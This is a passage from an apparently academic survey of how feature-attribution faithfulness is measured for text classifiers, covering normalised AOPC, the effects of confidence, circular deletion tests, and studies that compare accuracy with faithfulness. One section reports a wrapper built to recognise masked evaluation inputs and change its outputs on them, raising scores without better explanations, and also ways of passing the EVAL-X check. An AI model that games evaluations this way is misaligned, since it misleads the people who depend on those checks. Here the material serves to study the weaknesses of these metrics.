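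After rescaling, the exact attributions for $f_1$ and $f_2$ both get the best possible scores, which are 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency. Scores for imperfect attributions also become easier to interpret. Swapping the top two words in the attribution for $f_1$ lowers its raw comprehensiveness to 0.725. An attribution for $f_2$ that wrongly ranks $x_2$ above $x_3$ has the same raw score. But the normalised scores are 0.90 for $f_1$ and 0.68 for $f_2$, because 0.725 is much closer to the best possible raw score for $f_1$ than to the best possible raw score for $f_2$.

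The difficulty is finding the limits. An exact search tries all $N!$ orders of $N$ words, which is about 479 million orders for a 12-word text. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which keeps only the most promising orders:

1. Delete each word on its own, and keep the $B$ deletions with the largest falls.
2. Extend each of these by every remaining word, add the new fall to the running total, and again keep the best $B$.
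3. Continue until no words are left. The best total divided by $N$ is the estimated upper limit.
4. Repeat the search, keeping the smallest totals, to find the lower limit.

This takes on the order of $BN^2$ runs of the model, compared with $N$ for raw AOPC. With $B = 5$ on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, BERT took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and about ten minutes for one of 512. Researchers can reuse the limits for every attribution method they test on the same model and text. To choose $B$, Edin and colleagues double it until the limits stop changing. A value of 5 was enough for most of their datasets, but AG News, a set of news articles labelled by topic, needed 1,000. If $B$ is too small, the search may miss the true limits, and a normalised score can then fall outside 0 to 1.

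### Twelve models on five datasets

Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on twelve public models based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible faithfulness score was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A raw score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

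They then checked how much normalisation changes rankings, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. These are the correlations between raw and normalised rankings on the longer texts:

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Attribution methods, comprehensiveness | Attribution methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
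| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation often changed which model looked more faithful, but the size of the effect varied by dataset and metric. On AG News, the comprehensiveness rankings of models with and without normalisation had little in common. On the three review datasets, normalisation changed the comprehensiveness rankings only a little and the sufficiency rankings much more. With at most twelve models to rank, a few swaps can change the correlation between two rankings considerably.

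The rankings of attribution methods were more stable because $L$ and $U$ are fixed for one model and one text, so the method with the higher raw score also has the higher normalised score. The order can change only when researchers average over many texts, because normalisation gives more weight to texts whose limits are close together. Someone who only wants to choose an attribution method for a given classifier can therefore usually skip the extra computation.

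Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that compared raw AOPC scores across models, including Hase and colleagues' study of training on masked texts. They suggest re-evaluating these studies. The studies' findings may still be right, since raw and normalised scores often agree, but the raw scores alone don't establish them.

### What normalisation leaves unsolved

A normalised score still depends on how the model combines words. The OR and AND models have identical Shapley values of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, because each pair shares its credit equally. This attribution has a normalised comprehensiveness of 1 and a normalised sufficiency of 0.27 for the OR model, but 0.73 and 0 for the AND model. No single ranking of the words gets the best score on both measures for either model. For the AND model, the top two words must come from different pairs to get the best comprehensiveness,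 but they must be $x_1$ and $x_2$ to get the best sufficiency. A score short of the limit therefore isn't always a sign of a bad attribution.

The formula also fails when the order of deletion doesn't matter. If four words have equal weights in a linear model, every order gives the same AOPC, so the normalised score is zero divided by zero. When the limits are close but not equal, normalisation magnifies small differences between attributions.

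Both limits also come from the model's behaviour on texts with missing words, so normalisation inherits the out-of-distribution problem.

Large differences between models remained after normalisation. On long Yelp reviews, the best attribution method was DecompX, which traces contributions through every component of a transformer. Its normalised comprehensiveness was 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model fits the simplifying assumptions of attribution methods less well, for example because words interact more in it, but they did not test this. For any model and any text, some order of deletion scores 1 by definition. The lower score for the RoBERTa model therefore means that the attribution methods tested were further from that order, not that the model is impossible to explain.

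### Similar macro-F1, different fidelity

Other deletion scores have similar problems. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, masked words from the highest attribution score down until the predicted label changed. Their fidelity score is 100% minus the average percentage of tokens masked by that point, so higher is supposed to be better. They used integrated gradients to explain BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets:

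| Dataset | Macro-F1, BERT | Macro-F1, RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT | Fidelity, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 49.1 | 45.5 |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 90.3 | 90.7 | 30.4 | 11.8 |
| Civil Comments (toxicity) | 83.6 | 83.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Tweets about climate change | 65.0 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 72.2 |

On the Wikipedia comments, the two models had almost the same macro-F1, but BERT's fidelity was more than twice as high. The models differed mainly in how often masking changed the label. RoBERTa kept its original label on 86% of the comments however many words were masked, while BERT did so on only 9%. About 91% of the comments are not toxic, and removing words from a harmless comment is very unlikely to make it toxic. RoBERTa's behaviour therefore seems more sensible than BERT's, but it lowers the fidelity score.

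A film-review example shows how a good attribution can fail this test. A classifier gave "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% probability of being positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" reduced this to 71.7%, but masking two more words raised it to 94.8%. The label never changed, so the attribution got the worst possible score even though its top three words mattered.

Crothers and colleagues propose calling what these scores measure "sensitivity to iterative masking" instead of faithfulness. They think the scores are useful for comparing explanations of one model, but advise against using them to compare models. Edin and colleagues think normalisation makes comparisons of AOPC between models valid. However, Crothers and colleagues' main objection, that models respond unpredictably to heavily masked texts, also applies to normalised scores.

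### Confidence limits the score

Suppose a classifier gives its predicted label a probability of $c$. Deleting words can't reduce this below 0 or raise it above 1, so comprehensiveness, which is the drop in probability, must lie between $c - 1$ and $c$. AOPC averages these drops, so it can't exceed $c$ either. Even with a perfect attribution, a model that is 60% confident can't score above 0.60 on comprehensiveness, while one that is 95% confident can reach 0.95.

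Confidence has the opposite effect on sufficiency, where lower is better. The best possible value is $c - 1$, which is −0.05 for the confident model and −0.40 for the less confident one. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) points out this trade-off. Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency can't be more than 1, whatever the value of $c$.

A classifier's confidence can change without any change in its accuracy. Many two-class classifiers calculate a raw score $z$ and convert it into a probability with the formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$. If $z$ is 3 for a full review and −1 after the word "great" is deleted, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.27, so the comprehensiveness of "great" is 0.68. Dividing all raw scores by a positive constant is a common correction for overconfident models, and it never changes a label because positive scores stay positive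 and negative scores stay negative. Dividing by 2 changes the probabilities to 0.82 and 0.38, and comprehensiveness falls to 0.44. The classifier is as accurate as before and relies on the same words, but its explanation appears much less faithful.

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, had already proposed a correction for confidence. They divide comprehensiveness by the "null difference", the fall in probability from the full text to an empty one:

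$$\text{normalised comprehensiveness} = \frac{m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j}{m(x)_j - m(\varnothing)_j}$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the empty text, and they limit the result to between 0 and 1. They rescale sufficiency in a similar way. This rescaling is meant to account for both a model's default label and its confidence. For example, their RoBERTa classifier for personal attacks on Wikipedia labelled an empty text "no attack", so an empty rationale for a harmless comment scored almost perfectly on sufficiency. After normalisation, rationales for this class were barely more informative than an empty text.

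Carton and colleagues also found that more accurate models can get worse scores on the same rationales. They tested human-written rationales on four types of classifier. RoBERTa was the most accurate, but on five of six datasets the rationales had lower sufficiency for RoBERTa than for the much simpler logistic regression or random forest. (They define sufficiency so that higher is better.) Some of these differences may be real, since a better model can use evidence that the annotators left out. But the scores alone can't separate real differences from the effects of the models' confidence and default labels.

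This form of normalisation soon came into use, for example in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021), which uses an all-zero input as the empty text. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* uses a simpler method, dividing by the original probability. This raises the maximum score to 1 for every model but does not account for the default label.

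Neither correction solves the problem with $f_1$ and $f_2$. Both models output 1 for the full text and 0 for the empty one, so dividing by either quantity leaves their scores at 0.75 and 0.90. Normalised AOPC corrects for this problem, but it would fully remove the effect of confidence only if a change in confidence scaled every fall in output by the same factor. Halving the raw scores doesn't do that.

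### A wrapper that raises scores without changing predictions

Hsia and colleagues showed how far a model's scores can rise while its labels and attributions stay almost exactly the same. They wrapped a BERT classifier in a second system that treats masked texts differently:

1. Take the original classifier and an attribution method, and define the rationale as the 10% of tokens with the highest scores.
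2. Train a detector to recognise whether an input is a full text, a rationale by itself, or a text without its rationale. In the last two cases, the detector also identifies the label that the rationale was for.
3. If the input is a full text, return the original classifier's output.
4. If it is only a rationale, give the corresponding label a probability of 1.
5. If the rationale is missing, give that label a probability of 0.

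People using the classifier on ordinary texts would notice no difference, because the wrapper only changes its behaviour on the texts used for the faithfulness test. These are the results on a dataset of film reviews:

| Attribution method | F1, before and after | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 92.4 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.4 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
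| LIME | 92.4 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random | 92.4 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the wrapper, random attributions scored much higher on comprehensiveness than LIME did without it. Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on average, because the original classifier was already about 86% confident when it saw only the rationale. Comprehensiveness didn't reach its maximum because the detector made some mistakes. On two other datasets, such mistakes also lowered F1, by at most 1.5 points.

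A better faithfulness score therefore doesn't necessarily reflect better explanations, even when accuracy is unchanged. Accuracy depends only on the model's behaviour on full texts, while comprehensiveness and sufficiency also depend on its behaviour on texts with words removed.

The wrapped model loses confidence when the chosen words are missing, so in a sense it depends on them, and the higher scores are arguably correct. But this dependence has nothing to do with how the model labels a full review, which is what people usually want explained. Normalised AOPC may not reveal the manipulation either, because the wrapper makes confidence drop unusually far when the chosen words are deleted, which could raise the upper limit along with the score.

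Requiring that training has prepared the model for the altered texts, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* does, is also not enough, because Hsia and colleagues' detector was trained on such texts, but only to recognise them. A stricter condition would also have to specify what the model learned to do with the altered texts.

### Gaming EVAL-X

Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, a check for rationales that secretly encode the label. Some classifiers have a selector, which picks words as the rationale, and a predictor, which sees only those words. When the two are trained together, the selector could learn to pick a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. The predictor could then predict the label perfectly from punctuation that has nothing to do with the film.

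EVAL-X tests for this with a separate model, trained on randomly masked texts and their correct labels. This model predicts the label from the selected words. If its accuracy is much lower than the original classifier's, the words probably encode the label instead of providing evidence for it. Hsia and colleagues set the threshold at a drop of 10%.

A method that uses only the classifier's predicted label got past this check. For a review labelled positive, it selects the words in the text that are most typical of positive reviews in the training data. With one word per review, the EVAL-X model was only 61.5% accurate, so the method failed the check. With 10 words, accuracy rose to 83.7%, above the threshold, and with 100 words it matched the original classifier's accuracy of about 92.5%. A second method, which trained several copies of the EVAL-X model and chose words that produced the desired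 label, also passed with 50 or more words.

The selected words may well be good evidence that a review is positive, so it is debatable whether their passing EVAL-X was an error. But the method did not test whether the classifier had used them. Passing EVAL-X shows that a rationale could justify a label, not that it explains the model's prediction.

### Are the tests attribution methods themselves?

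A more basic criticism also applies to comparisons on a single model. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that a deletion test is itself an attribution method. A test that deletes one word and records the fall in probability calculates the same quantity as leave-one-out, which scores each word by the effect of deleting it. When this test is used to judge other methods, it only measures how closely they agree with leave-one-out.

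To demonstrate this, Ju and colleagues compared three attribution methods on a BERT classifier for SST-2. Leave-one-out deletes a word. Marg replaces it with words that a language model considers likely. HEDGE covers the rest of the text with padding tokens and examines what remains. Ju and colleagues then varied how the test altered the text (higher scores are better):

| Alteration used in the test | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
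|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the top-scored words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace the top-scored words with likely ones | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Cover the low-scored words with padding | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method did best on the test that most resembled it. Some of the gaps were small, but the pattern means researchers could make a new method look best by choosing a test that resembles it. Ju and colleagues concluded that nobody should use these tests to rank attribution methods.

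Some tests check whether the attribution scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the text and its output on a baseline. These tests are similarly circular because, as Sarpong and Commey note, methods with this property built in, such as integrated gradients, pass automatically.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, accept the equivalence but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, researchers should search directly for the explanation with the best scores. They did this with beam search, which Edin and colleagues later adapted to find the limits of AOPC. With a RoBERTa classifier on SST, beam search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020. LIME, the best of the usual methods, scored 0.682 and 0.033 and took slightly longer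 to run.

Optimising for a faithfulness score may make it a worse measure of faithfulness, as Goodhart's law warns. Zhou and Shah tested for this in several ways. Their rankings also required the fewest deletions to change the label, 25.2% of the words compared with 28.1% for LIME. When they added random noise to the rankings, the scores fell only slightly faster than those of other methods, so the search had not depended much on a few fragile combinations of words.

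They also planted words that decided the label. When the planted text was a single word, the search and LIME both found it every time. When it was a whole sentence added only to texts of one class, the search did best, with a precision of 0.92 against 0.84 for LIME. But when sentences were added to both classes, the search's precision was 0.67 and LIME's was 0.72. Optimising for deletion scores therefore produced reasonable attributions, though not always the best ones.

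Deletion tests are circular because an attribution method can run the same deletions as the evaluator and return whichever attribution scores best. Planted-word tests avoid this because the method isn't given the answer, which is the list of planted words. Zhou and Shah compare this with measuring accuracy, where the classifier isn't given the correct labels.

Zhou and Shah's results also suggest that Ju and colleagues' criticism is overstated. Leave-one-out scored only 0.509 on comprehensiveness, well below LIME, although both leave-one-out and the comprehensiveness test work by deleting words. In a sentence such as "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", deleting one adjective may have no effect, so leave-one-out can miss all three. A test that deletes several words together can detect that they matter. Agreement with a full deletion test is therefore more informative than agreement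 with leave-one-out, but it still depends on how the test alters the text.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, mention normalising AOPC to make it less sensitive to the model's original confidence. They still object that someone can optimise a deletion score to find the most damaging sequence of changes, which need not describe how the model behaves on intact inputs. They instead keep the top-scored features and retrain only the network's final layer on the reduced inputs, which adapts the model to missing features while leaving most of it unchanged. High accuracy after retraining counts in favour of the attribution. However, comparing this accuracy across models could simply favour the more accurate classifier.

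Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right test depends on how the attribution will be used. Each test checks only one of three things an attribution could mean: that the prediction depends on the top words, that those words are enough to produce it, or that the scores predict the effect of each change to the input.

The main example is the notice US lenders must send to rejected credit applicants, stating the "principal reasons" for the decision. Official guidance suggests comparing the applicant with the average applicant, or with those who were only just approved. That is a reason to test an explanation against the profile of a real applicant instead of an empty application. It leaves some choices open, but it is less arbitrary than picking whichever test a new method does best on.

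This approach can justify a test for a particular use, but it doesn't make the scores comparable between models. When Shanklin and colleagues rewrite existing tests in a common form, they require only that the new version rank explanations of the same prediction in the same order as the original, so the scale can differ for every model and every text.

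## Studies that score accuracy and faithfulness on the same classifiers

Several research groups have published accuracy and faithfulness scores for the same classifiers, often in the same table. Raw faithfulness scores also depend on each model's confidence and on how it combines words, so a table in which more accurate classifiers score higher may not show that their attributions are more faithful. The tables do show how far the two measures can diverge, and they allow a rough check of some claims about how accuracy and faithfulness are related.

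### ERASER

DeYoung and colleagues built the ERASER benchmark, posted in 2019 and published in 2020, so that researchers could compare explanations on common data. It combines seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. The texts range from sentence pairs averaging 16 tokens to reports of clinical trials averaging 4,761. The published results table has separate columns for task performance, agreement with the human rationales, and faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues chose not to merge these into one ranking, and called the table a "results board" instead of a leaderboard.

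Some of DeYoung and colleagues' baseline models select a few words and then classify the text from those words alone. The researchers consider these models faithful by construction, so they report only performance and agreement with human rationales. They found no strong correlation between the two. On CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, one model answered 47.7% of questions correctly and matched the human rationales with an F1 of 0.331. Another answered only 34.4% correctly but matched them with an F1 of 0.519.

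The other baselines use the whole text, and an attribution method scores every word. These are those baselines' comprehensiveness scores, averaged over several deletion steps. Performance is accuracy for CoS-E and macro-F1 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Performance | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 0.429 | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
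| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.471 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| CoS-E (everyday knowledge) | 0.487 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.655 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.870 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow?) | 0.960 | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |
| Film reviews | 0.970 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |

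Each row describes a single classifier, so performance is the same for every attribution method, while comprehensiveness can vary fourfold. The rows are hard to compare with each other. DeYoung and colleagues observed that when a model did poorly on its task, the attribution methods barely differed from random scores. The first two rows fit this pattern, but their datasets also have by far the longest documents, which DeYoung and colleagues could process only by replacing BERT with older word vectors. The later rows don't all fit the pattern either. Under LIME, the film-review classifier scored lower on comprehensiveness than the CoS-E classifier, which got fewer than half of its questions right.

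On the clinical trials, attention agreed with the human rationales far better than any other method, scoring 0.506 compared with 0.014 for random attributions. But its comprehensiveness was no better than random, meaning that removing its top words changed the classifier's prediction no more than removing random words. Someone choosing an attribution method by its agreement with people would have picked attention despite this result.

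### HateXplain

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) trains all its models for the same task, which makes them easier to compare. The dataset has 20,148 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority label was used. Mathew and colleagues left out the 919 posts on which all three disagreed. For hateful and offensive posts, annotators also highlighted the words that justified the label, about 5.5 words in an average post of 23. The faithfulness tests therefore use the five highest-scored tokens as the rationale.

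These results use LIME. Two of the models were also trained to match their attention weights to the human highlights, a method that later researchers developed further.

| Model | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.595 | 0.421 | −0.051 |
| Recurrent network with attention | 0.621 | 0.308 | −0.075 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network | 0.627 | 0.316 | −0.082 |
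| Recurrent network with attention, trained on highlights | 0.629 | 0.343 | −0.075 |
| BERT | 0.690 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT, trained on highlights | 0.698 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

Mathew and colleagues concluded that even models that classify very well do not score high on plausibility and faithfulness. In their table, however, the more accurate models tended to do better on comprehensiveness. The two most accurate models have the two highest scores, and the rank correlation between accuracy and comprehensiveness across the six models is about 0.66. The sufficiency scores do support the conclusion. Lower sufficiency is better, and its rank correlation with accuracy is about 0.49, so the more accurate models tended to do worse.

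Neither correlation is reliable. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The correlation between accuracy and comprehensiveness also depends heavily on which models are included. The least accurate network scores higher on comprehensiveness than three more accurate ones, and without it the two measures would rank the remaining models in exactly the same order. If the two BERT models were dropped instead, the correlation would be −0.2. So the positive correlation mostly reflects a difference between BERT and the older networks, which differ in much more than accuracy.

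Which model looks more faithful also depends on the attribution method. With attention in place of LIME, ordinary BERT has a comprehensiveness of 0.447 and a sufficiency of 0.057, while the version trained on highlights has 0.424 and 0.160. The version trained on highlights therefore looks less faithful by both measures, though it looks more faithful by both with LIME. The two models' accuracy differs by 0.008, or about 15 posts in a test set of roughly 1,900. Mathew and colleagues also found that giving the human highlights more weight in training improved classification and sufficiency but lowered comprehensiveness.

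The paper's table has no random baseline, so it is unclear whether even 0.500 is a high score for these models. Its more cautious claim, that accurate models cannot always provide plausible and faithful rationales, is easier to defend.

### The same classifier on unfamiliar texts

Accuracy can also change without any change to the model. For example, a classifier trained on film reviews usually makes more mistakes on restaurant reviews. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) found that attributions often did not become less faithful when a classifier was tested outside its training domain.

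They fine-tuned BERT on six collections of reviews, in two groups of three. The first group was film-review sentences (SST), longer film reviews (IMDB) and business reviews (Yelp), and the second was Amazon reviews of digital music, groceries and musical instruments. They tested each classifier on its own kind of review and, without retraining, on the other two kinds in its group. They used five attribution methods and a random baseline, and normalised comprehensiveness by the fall in probability on a blank input, as Carton and colleagues had proposed.

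The best attribution method throughout was scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. These are the results for the first group:

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Comprehensiveness, scaled attention | Comprehensiveness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SST | 90.1 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| SST | IMDB | 84.3 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| SST | Yelp | 87.9 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| IMDB | IMDB | 91.1 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
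| IMDB | SST | 85.8 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 91.0 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Yelp | Yelp | 96.9 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Yelp | SST | 86.8 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 88.6 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Over both groups, F1 fell in all 12 moves to a new kind of review, though by only 0.1 from IMDB to Yelp. The comprehensiveness of scaled attention rose in 7 of the 12, but that of random scores rose in 10, and random scores can't have become more faithful. Deleting words, important or not, did more relative damage on unfamiliar reviews. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore called the increases misleading, and recommended trusting an attribution method on new kinds of text only if it beats a random baseline there.

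Subtracting the random score from the scaled-attention score gives a rough correction. The difference grew in 6 of the 12 moves, shrank in 5 and stayed the same in 1. So even with this correction, faithfulness did not consistently fall when accuracy fell.

*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) later used the same settings and got a result closer to the original expectation. Its faithfulness scores were higher on familiar reviews than on unfamiliar ones for every dataset except Yelp. Because two studies with such similar designs disagree, it would be unwise to base a rule on either.

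Chrysostomou and Aletras also looked for a link between faithfulness and the accuracy of a second classifier trained only on the words an attribution method selected. They expected methods with better faithfulness scores to select more useful words. The rank correlations ranged from −0.67 to 0.97, and only 4 of 36 were statistically significant. One of the negative correlations was for a model trained on Yelp and tested on SST. Scaled attention had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency there, but the classifier trained on the words it selected had an F1 of 59.3, compared with 67 to 70 for the other methods.

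### Compressed language models

Compressing one model step by step is a convenient way to get many related classifiers to measure. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* does this with five language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on eight datasets. It removes up to 16 of each model's 32 or 36 attention layers, starting with those that change their input least, and computes LIME and KernelSHAP attributions for 200 texts per dataset.

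Removing eight layers usually lowered accuracy by less than 0.06, but the faithfulness scores often changed much more, in either direction. Removing one layer from Llama-3 lowered its accuracy on BoolQ from 0.821 to 0.820, while its comprehensiveness under LIME fell from 0.384 to 0.088. With four layers removed, comprehensiveness was back up to 0.342. On TweetEval, a tweet sentiment task, removing 16 layers from the same model lowered accuracy from 0.520 to 0.350 and raised comprehensiveness from 0.016 to 0.272.

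On SST-2, Llama-2 had an accuracy of 0.491 at every reported level of pruning, which suggests that it gave almost every sentence the same label. Its comprehensiveness still varied between −0.012 and 0.246.

These swings depended on the task. The paper reports that faithfulness was unstable in ways that accuracy was not for 24 of 30 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method on sentiment tasks, but for none of 30 on multiple-choice questions. One possible explanation it gives is that the multiple-choice answers are longer, so the scores average over more tokens and are less noisy.

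The five models before pruning also offer another look at the HateXplain pattern. The published figures give these rank correlations for the datasets with two or three classes, where a positive number in the last column means that more accurate models had worse sufficiency:

| Dataset | Accuracy and comprehensiveness | Accuracy and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow?) | 0.9 | 1.0 |
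| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| TweetEval | 0.3 | −0.1 |

On four of the five datasets, the more accurate models tended to have better comprehensiveness and worse sufficiency, as in HateXplain. Confidence alone could produce this pattern, because more accurate models are often more confident and confidence tends to raise both scores. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* similarly says that its pruned models' scores may have fallen partly because their average confidence did. The correlations also largely compare Qwen-3 with the other models, because the two Qwen-3 models were the most accurate on all five datasets and had the highest comprehensiveness on four. On the three multiple-choice datasets, the correlations between accuracy and comprehensiveness were −0.5, −0.1 and 0.7.

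Quantization also compresses a model, by storing its parameters with fewer bits. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, compared three quantization techniques on six models of up to 72 billion parameters. No technique was consistently best for accuracy, explanation quality and faithfulness. The study covers written explanations and edited examples, so it provides little evidence about feature attributions.

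### Multilingual models

*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024) compares ten monolingual models with two multilingual ones, mBERT and XLM-R, each trained on about a hundred languages. The comparison covers 15 tasks in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. Zhao and Aletras normalised each faithfulness score with a blank input, then divided it by the score for random attributions, so anything above 1 is better than random.

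Accuracy was similar within each pair of models, differing by at most 0.031, but faithfulness was not. The French RoBERTa model had an average accuracy of 0.822 and a comprehensiveness of 1.510. XLM-R was more accurate on the same tasks, at 0.851, but its comprehensiveness was 1.055, barely above random. Between French BERT and mBERT, the more accurate model also had the higher comprehensiveness. Across all ten pairs, the more accurate model had the higher comprehensiveness in five and the lower in five, as one would expect if accuracy and comprehensiveness were unrelated.

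Much of the difference in faithfulness may come from how the models split words into tokens. Zhao and Aletras found larger gaps where the multilingual model broke words into more pieces. The gaps mostly disappeared with their soft metrics, which remove words in proportion to their attribution scores. So it isn't certain that the monolingual and multilingual models really differed in faithfulness.

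Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, asked two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, to label texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic or Bengali. For each text, the models also had to quote the words that served as evidence and explain the decision. The explanation was either in the text's language or in English. The study defines comprehensiveness as the share of texts whose label changes when the quoted words are masked.

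Asking for English explanations changed accuracy by at most 0.01 but lowered comprehensiveness in all 24 combinations of task, language and model. Comprehensiveness dropped most for Qwen on Hindi fact-checking, from 0.579 to 0.101, while accuracy went from 0.741 to 0.735. The models chose the evidence themselves, so these scores measure how well a model identifies the words that matter to its own predictions, not how well an attribution method does.

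Qwen was more accurate than Llama on all three tasks in English. It was also more comprehensive on e-SNLI and fact checking. On HateXplain, Llama was more comprehensive but less accurate in all nine combinations of input and explanation language.

### One model, several prompts

A language model's accuracy as a classifier also depends on the wording of the prompt. Basu and Chakraborty gave GPT-2 several prompts for each of four tasks and recorded its accuracy and how often its attributions beat random selections of words.

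On SST-2, accuracy ranged from 52% to 74% across five prompts. Attention had its highest win rate, 72.7%, with the least accurate prompt, and a win rate of 60.3% with the most accurate. The rank correlation between accuracy and win rate was −0.3. On e-SNLI, GPT-2 had an accuracy of 31% with one prompt, slightly worse than guessing among three labels, so it had not learned the task. Attention was still very good at identifying the words behind its answers, with a win rate of 95.5%. Gradient attributions for the same prompt had a win rate of 24.0%, far worse than random.

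### Whether there is a general correlation

None of these studies used normalised AOPC. Chrysostomou and Aletras, Zhao and Aletras, and Basu and Chakraborty normalised their scores using a blank input and compared their results with random selections. ERASER reports scores for random selections but no normalised scores, and the HateXplain, pruning and explanation-language studies used unnormalised scores. Edin and colleagues showed that normalisation can change which model looks more faithful, so the correlations in the HateXplain and pruning results could weaken or reverse if the scores were normalised.

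The clearest positive correlations between accuracy and faithfulness come from those unnormalised scores. Results with more careful controls, such as the ten pairs of monolingual and multilingual models, show no consistent relation. The classifiers' confidence may therefore have produced most of the correlation, but this is only a reasonable guess because the studies also differ in their models, tasks and attribution methods.

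The evidence that accuracy and faithfulness can diverge is much stronger than the evidence for a general correlation between them. Accuracy can stay within 0.01 while comprehensiveness falls by more than three quarters, and an attribution method can reliably find the words a model used even when the model's accuracy is at chance. No study has established a general correlation, positive or negative. A proper test would need many classifiers trained on the same data with a wide range of accuracies, the same attribution methods for all of them, and scores normalised for each model.

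Some researchers still assume that accuracy and faithfulness are correlated. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) measures faithfulness by how strongly the quality scores of its attributions correlate with the published benchmark accuracy of three language models. With only three models, a high correlation can easily arise by chance. The method would also give a lower faithfulness score to attributions that perfectly describe a weak model, such as GPT-2 on e-SNLI, because their high quality scores would not match the model's low accuracy.

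## Training or building classifiers for both accuracy and faithfulness

Most attribution methods are designed to describe a finished classifier. Researchers can also make the classifier itself easier to describe, either by limiting which words it uses as input or by adding a term to its training objective. The changed classifier may label texts differently, so any gain in faithfulness could lower its accuracy.

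### Models that see only the selected words

In a select-then-predict model, a selector reads the whole text and picks a rationale, and a predictor labels the text from those words alone. Words outside the rationale can't directly affect the predictor, however complicated it is.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola proposed an influential version in 2016, in which a selector chooses the words that a classifier sees. The selector gives each word a probability of being kept and uses these probabilities to draw a random selection, called the rationale. Training adjusts the selector and the classifier to make the predicted label more accurate, with penalties for rationales that are long or scattered. Because keeping or dropping a word is a yes-or-no choice, the selector can't learn by ordinary gradient training. It has to learn from random samples instead, which makes the results unstable.

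Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, introduced a simpler method called FRESH:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts.
2. Score the words in each text by attention or gradients. Keep either the top-scored words or the best unbroken passage, up to a fixed length.
3. Train a second classifier on these snippets alone, and use it for all predictions.

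The scores in step 2 don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because that classifier is used only to select words. The faithfulness guarantee applies to the second classifier, whose only input is those words.

These are macro-F1 scores for the best variant of each method. All the models use BERT or a close relative.

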